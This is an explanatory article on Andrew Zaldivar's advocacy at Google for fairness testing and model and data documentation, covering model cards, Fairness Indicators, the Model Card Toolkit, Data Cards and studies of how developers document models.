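# Andrew Zaldivar's advocacy for model and data documentation at Google

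## Zaldivar's role at Google and the idea of a model card

Andrew Zaldivar trained as a cognitive neuroscientist and later taught machine-learning developers, on Google's behalf, how to check their models for unfair results and how to document their models and datasets. His public work on the subject begins in 2018 and consists of blog posts, conference talks, workshops and a few co-authored papers. He argues throughout that developers should test for fairness and write documentation as part of ordinary development rather than at the end. He did most of this work in teams, often promoting tools that colleagues had built.

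### Career and job

According to his undated Google Research staff biography, Andrew Zaldivar earned his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, and held a fellowship at Insight Data Science before he joined Google. He was first a senior strategist in the Trust & Safety group, where he used machine learning to automate and scale up the fight against abuse of Google's products. He then moved to the company's AI group as a developer advocate, a job that involves teaching outside developers to use the company's tools and bringing back their feedback. He signed himself "Developer Advocate, Google AI" in November 2018 and "Senior Developer Relations Engineer, Google Research" in November 2022, his latest dated title.

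Google Research describes Zaldivar's job as developing, evaluating and promoting tools for building socially responsible AI. Because the company pays him to promote these tools, he is a good source on what they do and how Google wants people to use them. He is a weaker source on how well they work, so his own favorable evaluations need support from elsewhere.

Zaldivar's warnings deserve more weight than his praise because his job encouraged praise. Much of his promotional post *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library* (Zaldivar, 2020) describes ways the library can fail. For example, fairness constraints can contradict each other and leave the developer with a very inaccurate model.

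### Google's principles and TensorFlow

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. The *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) calls them a charter for how the company develops AI and which applications it pursues. The second principle, "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", is the closest to Zaldivar's work. Xu and Doshi (2019) cited it in *Fairness Indicators* when they launched a Google tool for measuring a model's errors by group.

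Alongside the principles, Google released recommended practices for developers inside and outside the company, and Google's *Responsible AI* reports quarterly updates to them. In *Introduction to Fairness in Machine Learning*, Zaldivar (2018) explained how the principles and practices are related. Under the principle he discussed, people should recognise that algorithms and datasets are products of their environment and can produce unfair outcomes. Under the matching practice, developers should understand the limits of their own algorithm and dataset, a problem he called "far from solved".

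TensorFlow, Google's open-source library for building and training machine-learning models, gave the company a way to put such advice in front of developers. Doshi and Zaldivar (2020) report in *Responsible AI with TensorFlow* that the library had "millions of downloads" and was used across Google. A fairness check that ships with TensorFlow is easily available to many people who would never have looked for one. This also helped Google commercially, because advice to test for fairness often came with advice to use Google's software, though the exercise that Zaldivar presented in 2018 also used pandas and scikit-learn, which are not Google products.

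### What he wrote, presented and contributed to

Zaldivar is the only named author of two posts, and he wrote both on behalf of others. The 2018 post introduces a training module on fairness "on behalf of many contributors", and Google's *A new course to teach people about fairness in machine learning* credits the module to the company's engineering education and ML fairness teams. He wrote the February 2020 post for the team behind a constrained optimization library for training models under fairness constraints. He credited ten other people with the library and its research papers. So when he writes "we developed", he means Google or a team within it.

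In 2019 Zaldivar spoke alone at two conferences run by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. In New York in April, he used TensorFlow to demonstrate how to check a system for unfair bias. In September, according to the abstract in O'Reilly's *AI transparency*, he went through existing frameworks that technologists can use to report where an AI system comes from, what it is for and how fairly it performs. The Sonoma Valley Authors Festival also lists him as a 2019 speaker in *Andrew Zaldivar, Ph.D*, but gives no talk title.

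All of Zaldivar's papers are joint work. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and states its intended use, limits and measured performance across groups and conditions. Zaldivar is the third of nine authors, but the order of names does not show which parts he wrote.

From 2021 Zaldivar worked on documenting datasets, regularly collaborating with Mahima Pushkarna, an interaction designer at Google. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas published a toolkit for this work, *Data Cards Playbook* (2021), and named Pushkarna and Zaldivar as its co-creators. All three presented it the same month at ACM FAccT, a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Pushkarna and Zaldivar then described the Data Card, a structured summary of a dataset, in *Data Cards* (2021), a position paper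 for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They followed it with a full conference paper written with Kjartansson, also titled *Data Cards* (2022), and presented the toolkit to a wider public in *The Data Cards Playbook* (2022).

In that last post the two call Data Cards "transparency artifacts", and the Playbook's online repository also uses the term for model cards. A transparency artifact is a structured document describing what a model or dataset is, how it was made and what it is suitable for. The presenters of the 2021 workshop defined transparency as sharing information about a system's behaviour and an organisation's processes, concisely and in plain language.

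| Date | Item | Authors or host | Zaldivar's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2018 | Post on the fairness training module | Zaldivar | Sole author, for many contributors |
| January 2019 | Model cards paper, presented in Atlanta | Mitchell and colleagues | Co-author, third of nine |
| 17 April 2019 | Talk on building fair and inclusive AI systems, New York | O'Reilly | Sole speaker |
| September 2019 | Talk on frameworks for transparent reporting | O'Reilly | Sole speaker |
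| 2019 | Festival appearance | Sonoma Valley Authors Festival | Speaker |
| 21 February 2020 | Post on the constrained optimization library | Zaldivar | Sole author, for the library's team |
| 29 June 2020 | Post on responsible AI tools in TensorFlow | Doshi and Zaldivar | Co-author, second of two |
| 5 March 2021 | Data Cards Playbook, first publication | Pushkarna and colleagues | Co-creator |
| March 2021 | Workshop on the Playbook, online | ACM FAccT | Co-presenter, one of three |
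| 2021 | Data Cards position paper | Pushkarna and Zaldivar | Co-author, second of two |
| June 2022 | Data Cards conference paper | Pushkarna and colleagues | Co-author, second of three |
| 17 November 2022 | Post on the Playbook | Pushkarna and Zaldivar | Co-author, second of two |

The table omits two launches because Zaldivar's colleagues wrote the announcements. Catherina Xu and Tulsee Doshi, both product managers, announced Fairness Indicators in December 2019. Their post on Google's AI blog thanks Zaldivar as one of five people outside the core team, but the copy they put on the TensorFlow blog doesn't name him. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020) announced software that fills in part of a model card automatically, and its acknowledgements list him among twenty names. Neither announcement specifies what he contributed.

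All of this work concerns fairness and transparency, and the June 2020 post also touches on privacy. The festival biography's phrase "the risks that AI can pose across cultures and societies" closely follows a sentence in his 2018 post about unfair outcomes, though it sounds broader. He takes no position in these works on other AI risks, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of human control.

### The model card

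When Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper, a developer who picked up someone else's trained model had no standard way to learn where it worked and where it failed. Systematic errors came to light after release, when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

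Other industries had faced the same problem earlier. Electronics makers publish datasheets that show how a component performs under different test conditions. Car safety testers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a one- or two-page record with nine sections. They offered the sections as a starting point for developers to adapt, and they filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

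| Section | What the developer provides | In the smile-detection card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users; uses out of scope | Fun applications, finding smiling photos, describing photos to blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
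| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Tested: gender and age group. Relevant but untested: race, skin type, camera, lighting |
| Metrics | Error measures, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
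| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise the spread of groups in the data | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for combinations | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken to reduce them | Faces of public figures; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps and further tests | Only two gender classes; no labels for race or skin type |

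The quantitative analyses are the most important part of the card. A model can have a high average accuracy and still fail a small group badly. Results for one characteristic at a time can mislead in the same way, which Mitchell and colleagues illustrate with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. Emma DeGraffenreid and others argued that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges answered that it hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were White women and the factory workers were Black men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job. Separate checks on women and on Black employees would both have missed this. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for results on combinations of groups, which they call intersectional results.

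With more combinations, each has fewer examples and its figures are less certain, which is one reason for the confidence intervals. Labeling is also difficult because race and gender are sensitive categories, and it is not always clear how a dataset should record them, or whether it should. The paper advises preferring labels that people chose for themselves, or else clearly marking the labels as an observer's perception.

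The smile card reports four error rates. Let TP be the number of smiling faces that the model marks as smiling, FN the smiling faces it misses, FP the unsmiling faces it wrongly marks as smiling, and TN the unsmiling faces it gets right. Then:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of unsmiling faces marked as smiling.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of smiling faces missed.
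- False discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong.
- False omission rate = FN / (FN + TN), the share of "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong.

Which type of error matters most depends on a person's relationship to the system. In a surveillance system, the operators may want few false negatives, while the people being watched may care more about false positives.

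At the 0.5 threshold, all four rates were low, between 0.04 and 0.14, but errors were uneven across groups. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so the model's "smiling" labels were least reliable for them. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the model missed a larger share of their smiles. Evaluating men and older people only as separate groups would have understated the false discovery problem for older men. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience, that it would work best where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, and that further training on images of older men might even out the results.

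Some of the gap for older men could reflect how common smiles are in that group, because a false discovery rate depends on this as well as on the model. Suppose a model wrongly marks 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 10% of smiling ones in every group. If half the faces in a group smile, 10% of the model's "smiling" labels are wrong, but if only one in five smiles, about 31% are wrong. This is a good reason to print all four rates side by side.

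A card's reliability also depends on the person who fills it in. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or accidental. They recommended using cards alongside outside audits, adversarial testing and better channels for user feedback.

Their second example covers a model from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. It compares the first and fifth versions on artificial sentences in which only the identity term changes. Version 1 did poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5 performed more evenly across terms, after the Perspective team had worked to reduce the bias. Some users had run into the first version's failures, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested that teams might catch such biases earlier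 if a model card were a standard part of every launch. Launch still comes late in a model's life, though, and developers can compare results across groups as soon as they have a trained model.

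## Putting fairness checks into the TensorFlow workflow

Zaldivar's November 2018 post introduced an exercise in which developers compare a model's errors for men and women right after training it. The exercise belongs to a fairness module in the Machine Learning Crash Course, Google's public online course for developers. Google designed the module as an hour of self-study on how human biases enter data, how to look for them before training and how to test a model's predictions for them. In one of its examples, people who describe a photo of bananas often leave out that they are yellow, because they mention colour only when it is unusual, so a model trained on such descriptions would misrepresent what bananas usually look like.

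### The notebook exercise

The exercise is a notebook, a web page on which a developer reads instructions and runs short blocks of code. Zaldivar stressed that it relied on tools "that may already exist in your development stack". Developers handle the data with pandas, draw charts with Seaborn, count errors with scikit-learn and train the model with TensorFlow. They also use Facets, a tool for exploring datasets visually, but need no special fairness software to begin.

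Zaldivar saw a risk in the notebook format, because a developer can easily run every cell in order and get a working model without thinking about whom it might fail. The notebook therefore has "FairAware" tasks between the cells, where the developer has to stop and answer questions. A public copy of the notebook, *Intro to ML Fairness*, contains four. The data come from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

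- Learners check the data for missing values, strange values and imbalances. About 67% of the records describe men.
- They sort the records by education, marital status and gender. Men outnumber women by more than five to one in the largest category of married people, while most other categories are roughly balanced, so the women missing from the data are mainly married women.
- They pick out features that could cause unfair results. If they choose gender, they see a warning that the imbalance could harm performance and a suggestion to sample women more heavily.
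- After training, they count the model's errors separately for women and men.

In the run Google's team reported, the model did better for men on both measures. Of the people it labelled as high earners, 75% of the men and 68% of the women actually earned over $50,000. It identified 48% of the men who earned that much, but only 37% of the women who did. The second gap is the clearer warning, because the first depends partly on how common high earners are in each group, as the false discovery rate does in the smile-detection card.

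The exercise also has a flaw that illustrates its own lesson. The code that loads the census data deletes every record with a missing value before the learner reaches the first task. The model answer to that task then says that missing values are "not a concern here". A learner who accepts that answer never asks whose records were deleted, or whether some groups lost more people than others.

The exercise covers only measurement, and its creators told learners that most techniques for handling a subgroup's characteristics inside a model were still open research. Zaldivar wanted to start a habit and hoped that a process like FairAware "will become part of your workflow", though he had no evidence yet that anyone would keep it up after the lesson. Google's *Fairness*, the module's undated online introduction, advises auditing the training data and evaluating predictions for bias before putting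 a model into production.

He took similar material to O'Reilly's New York conference in April 2019. According to the abstract for the 40-minute session, *Responsible AI practices* (2019), Zaldivar used a notebook and TensorFlow to cover setting concrete goals for fairness and inclusion, choosing representative data, checking for unfair bias and analysing performance, each with a demonstration the audience could try. He aimed the session at beginners who knew some Python and meant the methods for existing systems as well as new ones. The census exercise begins with a dataset and a prediction task already chosen, so the session's goal-setting step started the fairness work earlier.

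### Five steps from problem to monitoring

By June 2020 Google had fairness or privacy tools for most of the development process. Doshi and Zaldivar organized them into five steps and listed questions for developers to ask at each step. They recommended several tools per step, and the table lists one for each.

| Step | Questions for the developer | One tool on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | What am I building, and for whom? What happens to users when it fails? | People + AI Guidebook: questions and worksheets drawn from 40 Google product teams |
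| Collect and prepare data | Whom do the data represent? How did we sample and label them? What biases might they contain? | TensorFlow Data Validation: shows how data are distributed across slices and where there are gaps |
| Build and train the model | How do I protect privacy and consider fairness during training? | TensorFlow Constrained Optimization: trains a model under fairness constraints |
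| Evaluate the model | How well does it work for different users? Where does it fail, and why? | Fairness Indicators: compares error rates across slices |
| Deploy and monitor | How does it perform over time and in different situations? | ML Metadata: records the data and steps behind a model |

Doshi and Zaldivar expected developers to move back and forth between the steps. In one of their examples, a model screens people for a disease. While defining the problem, its developers should consider that it may work differently for children and adults. After release, they have to keep checking it, because a pandemic could change conditions enough that it stops working well. They may then need new data.

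In the post, Doshi and Zaldivar mainly argue that Google's tools should fit the steps developers already follow, so that fairness and privacy work sits in "a structure that is already familiar". They had observed that these steps are much the same whatever developers are building. Much of the benefit is saved effort, since developers are more likely to put off a check if they have to export their data and learn another program first. Many developers already watch their training metrics in TensorBoard, a dashboard for TensorFlow, and Fairness Indicators can display error rates by group in the same place. It also runs inside the model evaluation component of TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's production pipeline software.

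They gave no figures to show that embedding a tool makes people use it, but interviews with practitioners offer some support for the idea. Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning practitioners about fairness toolkits, including Fairness Indicators and Aequitas, an open-source competitor. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises their conclusion that toolkits needed to support more kinds of model and be easier to integrate into practitioners' workflows. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found the same recommendation in several of the 161 studies of commercial AI developers they reviewed for *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026).

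The tools are least helpful at the first step, where Doshi and Zaldivar ask when AI is "actually a valuable solution". A team can most easily drop a bad idea at this stage, but the two resources they list for it are a guidebook and a set of interactive explainers. From the second step on, developers get software that they can build into a pipeline and run every time, which helps because a busy team can skip a guidebook much more easily than a chart on its dashboard.

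### How Fairness Indicators works

Two of Zaldivar's colleagues, Doshi and Greer, announced the tool in *Build more inclusive TensorFlow pipelines with fairness indicators*, a talk at the 2019 TensorFlow World conference. Its purpose is to find groups for whom a model makes more mistakes than its overall score suggests. Take a model that flags toxic comments. A developer would use the tool as follows:

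1. Choose the slices, which are subsets of the test data to evaluate separately, such as comments that mention a particular identity.
2. Choose the thresholds. The model gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags comments that score above the threshold. A sample set-up in Google's guide to the tool uses 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
3. Run the evaluation. For each slice and threshold, the tool computes measures such as the false positive rate (here, harmless comments flagged) and the false negative rate (toxic comments missed), with confidence intervals.
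4. Pick a baseline slice and compare the others with it.
5. Click on the bar for a slice with poor results to open its individual examples in the What-If Tool.

Raising the threshold makes the system flag fewer comments, so it wrongly flags fewer harmless ones but misses more toxic ones. The gap between two groups may also grow or shrink. Checking several thresholds is useful because a team that looked only at 0.5 could miss a serious gap at the threshold it later uses in its product.

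Developers can use the What-If Tool to investigate causes by changing one feature of an example, running the model again and seeing whether the prediction changes. If replacing "gay" with "tall" in a harmless sentence changes the prediction from toxic to harmless, the model is probably reacting to the word "gay" itself. The developer can then check whether the training data contain too few harmless comments with that word.

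Xu and Doshi applied the tools to a real dataset of online comments from Jigsaw, a Google sister company that works on online abuse. They compared false positive rates for comments containing different gender-identity terms, because a moderation system that often flags harmless comments from or about a group will push that group out of the conversation.

An example shows why the slices matter. Suppose a moderation model scores 10,000 harmless comments, 500 of which mention an identity. It wrongly flags 20% of the comments that mention an identity and 5% of the rest.

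| Harmless comments | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity mentioned | 9,500 | 475 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Identity mentioned | 500 | 100 | 20% | 16.5% to 23.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 575 | 5.75% | 5.3% to 6.2% |

The overall rate of 5.75% is close to the larger group's rate, so a developer who saw only that figure would miss that the model is four times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it mentions an identity.

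The intervals use a standard approximation, in which the margin on either side of a rate *p* measured on *n* comments is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 500, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points. The two groups' intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

If the test data include only 20 harmless comments that mention an identity, and the model flags four of them, the rate is still 20%, but the margin of error grows to about 17.5 points. That gives an interval from 2.5% to 37.5%. This approximation is crude for so few comments, and an exact calculation gives roughly 6% to 44%. Either way, the developer cannot tell whether the problem is slight or severe. The developer needs more test comments of this kind, which are far easier to collect before a launch date is close.

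Even with plenty of data, a slice may not measure what a developer wants. Anyone can write a comment that mentions gay people, so error rates sliced by keyword show how the model handles comments about gay people but reveal little about how it handles comments by gay users. The rates also depend on human labels, so if the labellers wrongly marked some comments as toxic, a model that copies their mistakes will look accurate. Xu and Doshi warned that good performance on every slice does not prove that a system is fair.

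By early 2026 Fairness Indicators had fallen behind TensorFlow, though Google had not abandoned it. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, recorded a change to the tool's code in April 2025. The newest version in its repository in February 2026, 0.48.0, depends on TensorFlow's June 2025 release of an evaluation library, and that release works only with TensorFlow 2.17. By May 2026 a contributor called vkarampudi was proposing changes, in *Prepare TFX for TensorFlow 2.21.0 compatibility*, to update the wider pipeline software. Google still describes Fairness Indicators as a beta in its introduction to the tool, seven years after its release.

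Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) examined 61 open-source fairness tools in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* and classed 63% as inactive. They singled out Fairness Indicators and the What-If Tool for accepting a high share of proposed code changes, although interest in the What-If Tool had declined after an early peak.

A bigger limitation is that Fairness Indicators mainly evaluates classifiers. A developer can count a classifier's wrong answers because it chooses from a fixed set, whereas a chatbot can write almost anything. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners working on generative models had trouble even defining a fair output, and that standard fairness libraries offered little help with conversations.

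### The objection that toolkits make ethics a technical job

A developer who finds a 15-point gap still has to persuade someone to act on it. Fixing the model may cost money or delay the launch, and the developer often has no authority over either. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, argue that ethics toolkits largely leave this problem out. They analysed 27 toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies, including the What-If Tool and Google's model cards. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists. Many also called for wider participation, for example by people the system might harm, but gave little guidance on how to arrange it. Only one included resources to help employees organise and gain more say over products.

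The objection challenges a central part of Doshi and Zaldivar's case for embedding, since they see it as an advantage that a tool fits into the existing process. Wong and colleagues worry that such a fit implies that a company need only add an activity or a discussion prompt, without changing its priorities or business model. A FairAware task is such a prompt. Hollanek, in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, likewise concludes from earlier reviews that most toolkits rest on a reductionist idea of ethics.

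Wong and colleagues studied the toolkits' own materials, not people using them, so their findings concern what toolkit makers expected of users. They recommend that toolkit makers support the non-technical side of the work, help users involve people without technical backgrounds, and treat ethics as a matter for collective action. They do not want developers to give up toolkits.

Doshi and Zaldivar had conceded part of the point in 2020. They called the issues "fundamentally sociotechnical", meaning they arise from people and institutions as well as software, and traced many fairness problems to histories of bias in the wider world. Besides better measurement and modelling, they asked for policy and design changes, rigorous reviews and a more diverse set of decision makers. But these requests come at the end of the post, after the five steps. The objection about power still applies, because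 none of the steps includes a review that can stop a launch, and the post has no advice for a developer whose manager wants to go ahead anyway.

Later studies of practitioners support both sides. In the early research that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, and some of those who had done so began with "water cooler conversations". In studies published after 2023, many described established procedures at their companies. Voria and colleagues found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn and adopt fairness toolkits. This is close to what Zaldivar hoped for in 2018, though it seems to depend heavily on the employer. It is also hard to know how much the toolkits contributed, because most of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

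More than 120 of the studies mention companies giving responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. In a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues, practitioners said tight deadlines had limited them to superficial bias checks. Practitioners also misused the software they had. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the results to justify calling their model fair.

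## Filling in model cards from pipeline records

In September 2019, Zaldivar gave a fifteen-minute keynote in San Jose on frameworks for transparent reporting. According to O'Reilly's abstract, such reporting should make intended uses clearer and discourage people from using a system in contexts it doesn't suit well. The abstract doesn't name any frameworks, but the keynote probably covered model cards. Its title included the phrase "AI provenance, usage, and fairness-informed evaluation", and Fang and Miao described model cards in almost the same words ten months later.

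Google's MediaPipe team had published a model card for each of its open-source vision models. Fang and Miao, both software engineers at Google, also wrote that the practical obstacle to making cards like these is the "substantial time and effort" they take. Someone has to analyse the data, test the model, often repeat the tests on subsets of the data, and explain the results to people who did not build the model.

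*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which an employee of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, wrote detailed cards for existing models. Each came to about 600 words and took 40 minutes on average. That leaves little time for testing a model on subsets of data, so evaluation probably takes more effort than writing the card.

Google's answer was the Model Card Toolkit, which reuses evaluation results that a team's pipeline has already recorded. Doshi and Zaldivar announced it in their June 2020 post, a month before its launch.

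### How the toolkit works

1. ML Metadata stores what each run of the pipeline used and produced: the data, statistics about the data, the trained model and its test results.
2. A JSON schema, which is a fixed list of fields in a format that programs can read, sets the structure of the card.
3. The toolkit reads the records and fills in the fields it can. As TensorFlow's *Model Card* explains, the training step supplies the model's name and version. Data statistics become graphs of the number of examples in each slice, and test results become graphs of performance by slice.
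4. The developer chooses which figures and graphs to show, then writes the intended uses, limitations, trade-offs and ethical considerations. Fang and Miao suggest using the limitations field to list any slice on which the model does poorly, along with ways to reduce the problem.
5. A template turns the completed fields into a readable web page. Developers can also write their own template for another format.

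Copying figures from the pipeline avoids typing errors, and a team that retrains its model can produce new graphs with little extra work. But the toolkit can only show slices that the team chose to evaluate. If nobody measured error rates by gender, the card will look complete without them. The toolkit therefore helps teams that already use something like Fairness Indicators much more than teams that have never tested for fairness.

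### The cats-and-dogs card

*Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency* (Shukla, 2020) demonstrates the software on a model that distinguishes cats from dogs. Shukla acknowledged that the example raises few serious questions about transparency, but it shows which parts of a model card a program can write.

| Field | Entry in the tutorial | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Fine-tuned MobileNetV2 model, version 1.0 | Pipeline records |
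| Validation data | Chart of the number of cat and dog images | Pipeline records |
| Performance | Accuracy overall, on cats and on dogs | Pipeline records |
| Owners and licence | Google's Model Cards team; Apache 2.0 | A person |
| Overview | Distinguishes cats from dogs, with high accuracy on both | A person |
| Use cases | Classifying images of cats and dogs | A person |
| Limitations | Cannot classify other animals | A person |
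| Ethical considerations | Avoid images without cats or dogs, which could lead to harmful results | A person |

The limitation is the most useful line for someone deciding whether to use the model, but a person has to think of it because the test results can't supply it. The test images show only cats and dogs, so the accuracy score doesn't measure how the model handles a photograph of a fox.

The overview has a different weakness because it includes a hand-typed claim about accuracy, which will stay the same if a later version of the model performs worse. A team that regenerates its graphs automatically still has to reread the text beside them.

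Shukla advised developers to show the finished card to colleagues outside the project and ask whether a policy maker could understand it. At the end of 2020, the toolkit gave developers the least help with the fields about uses, limitations and ethics, which needed the most thought. The team hoped to offer more guidance on them later.

The tutorial also shows what developers lose if they work outside TFX, Google's pipeline software. Shukla did not use ML Metadata, so the code calculates accuracy for each class, draws the bar charts and sets every field individually. Developers who work this way still get the list of fields and the template, but they lose the automatic connection between a card and the run that produced its figures, which makes it easier to leave an old number in a new card.

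### Adoption and maintenance

Few public projects used the toolkit. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, searched GitHub for programs that import it. After discarding false matches, they found one repository, compared with 23 others that had a recognisable model card in their README file. Their search could not cover private code, which includes many company production pipelines, so actual use was probably higher.

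Google later handed the toolkit to TFX Addons, a volunteer group. In *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*, codesue wrote that it would depend on the community for improvements, bug fixes and documentation. The code was last changed on 26 July 2023, according to the index ecosyste.ms, and the owner archived the repository in September 2024, which made it read-only. Yet in January 2026, Google's *Model Cards*, a web introduction to the format, still described the toolkit as "a valuable tool".

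### What developers write when documentation is voluntary

Hugging Face offers a larger test of whether developers routinely document their models when doing so is easier. The site displays each model's README file under the label "Model Card" and gives developers a template and training materials, but it does not check what they write. Liang and colleagues examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to identify the sections in each card.

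| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained the model and left out how well it worked or where it failed. When they reported results, they tended to give one score for the whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had designed model cards to correct.

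Few model cards have an environmental section, but it is the best evidence that automation gets a field filled in. Of the 639 cards with one, 542 used text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. Over time, the shares of cards with environmental and training sections grew, while the other sections became less common. Automation worked for a quantity that software could measure, but developers did not go on to write the rest of the card.

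Bhat and colleagues read fewer documents more closely. They collected 132, of which 50 came from Hugging Face, 28 from companies, 24 from GitHub projects with model cards and 30 from GitHub projects that did not mention model cards. They checked each document against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original proposal. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half of the documents contained an answer. Only 32% listed uses to avoid and 35% discussed ethics or bias, while fewer than 10% explained how the developers had tried to reduce an ethical problem. The Hugging Face documents covered about as much as the ones that never mentioned model cards, so labelling them model cards had apparently changed little.

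They concluded that encouragement has to come while developers are building the model, much as Zaldivar had argued since 2018. They built DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside the developer's notebook. It explains each section, links to good examples, connects sections to the relevant code and warns the developer about empty sections before export. DocML prompts developers to write the parts of a model card that the Model Card Toolkit can't fill in from automatic measurements.

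Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people who had experience sharing models. They randomly assigned eight to use the tool and eight to work without it, and gave everyone a notebook with a poor model card to improve. Three people with the tool added ethical considerations, and nobody without it did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the tool had no effect and three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would land in the DocML group one time in ten. The researchers had also reminded both groups about model cards beforehand, so the experiment could not show whether the tool would prompt someone who had forgotten about them.

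DocML did not make people better at catching mistakes. The card contradicted the notebook in three places, so each group of eight people had 24 chances to make a correction. The group with DocML made nine corrections and the other group made ten.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these cards, 376 included safety information, but much of it consisted of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without the tests or observed failures that would help a reader judge the risk.

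Model cards still cover technical fields more often than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Several categories that matter for transparency each appeared in fewer than half, and over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how to understand why the model gives its answers.

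Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to extract documentation from 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The software found documented limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. These figures may be too low, because it found no statement of intended use for any model, although many cards contain one. Software had filled in the description field for almost every model, but only 211 of the descriptions went beyond placeholder text. A tool that counts completed fields would therefore record nearly all of these models as having a description.

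Language models can now draft the sections that the Model Card Toolkit left to people. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used one to write cards for 48 models from the models' research papers and repository files, then compared them with human-written cards. About 54% of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the typical faulty card had one inaccurate section. The generated cards differed most from the human-written ones in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

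Toma and colleagues deliberately chose popular models with long, detailed cards and found that the research paper was the most useful input, but many neglected models have no paper. Stronger language models should make fewer errors, but they cannot provide results for a test that nobody ran, and a fluent draft could make the missing test harder to notice.

### Whether good cards attract users

Developers might document their models without any prompting if doing so brought them more users. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also followed 92 similar models whose documentation they left alone. They estimated the effect as follows, with each figure relative to a model's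 earlier downloads:

effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for models left alone)

Subtracting the second change removes any rise or fall that affected both groups. In the later batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the earlier batch, downloads rose 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect.

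Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden a benefit in the earlier batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. The positive result comes from 16 models, which is too few to justify expecting a 29% gain from writing a card.

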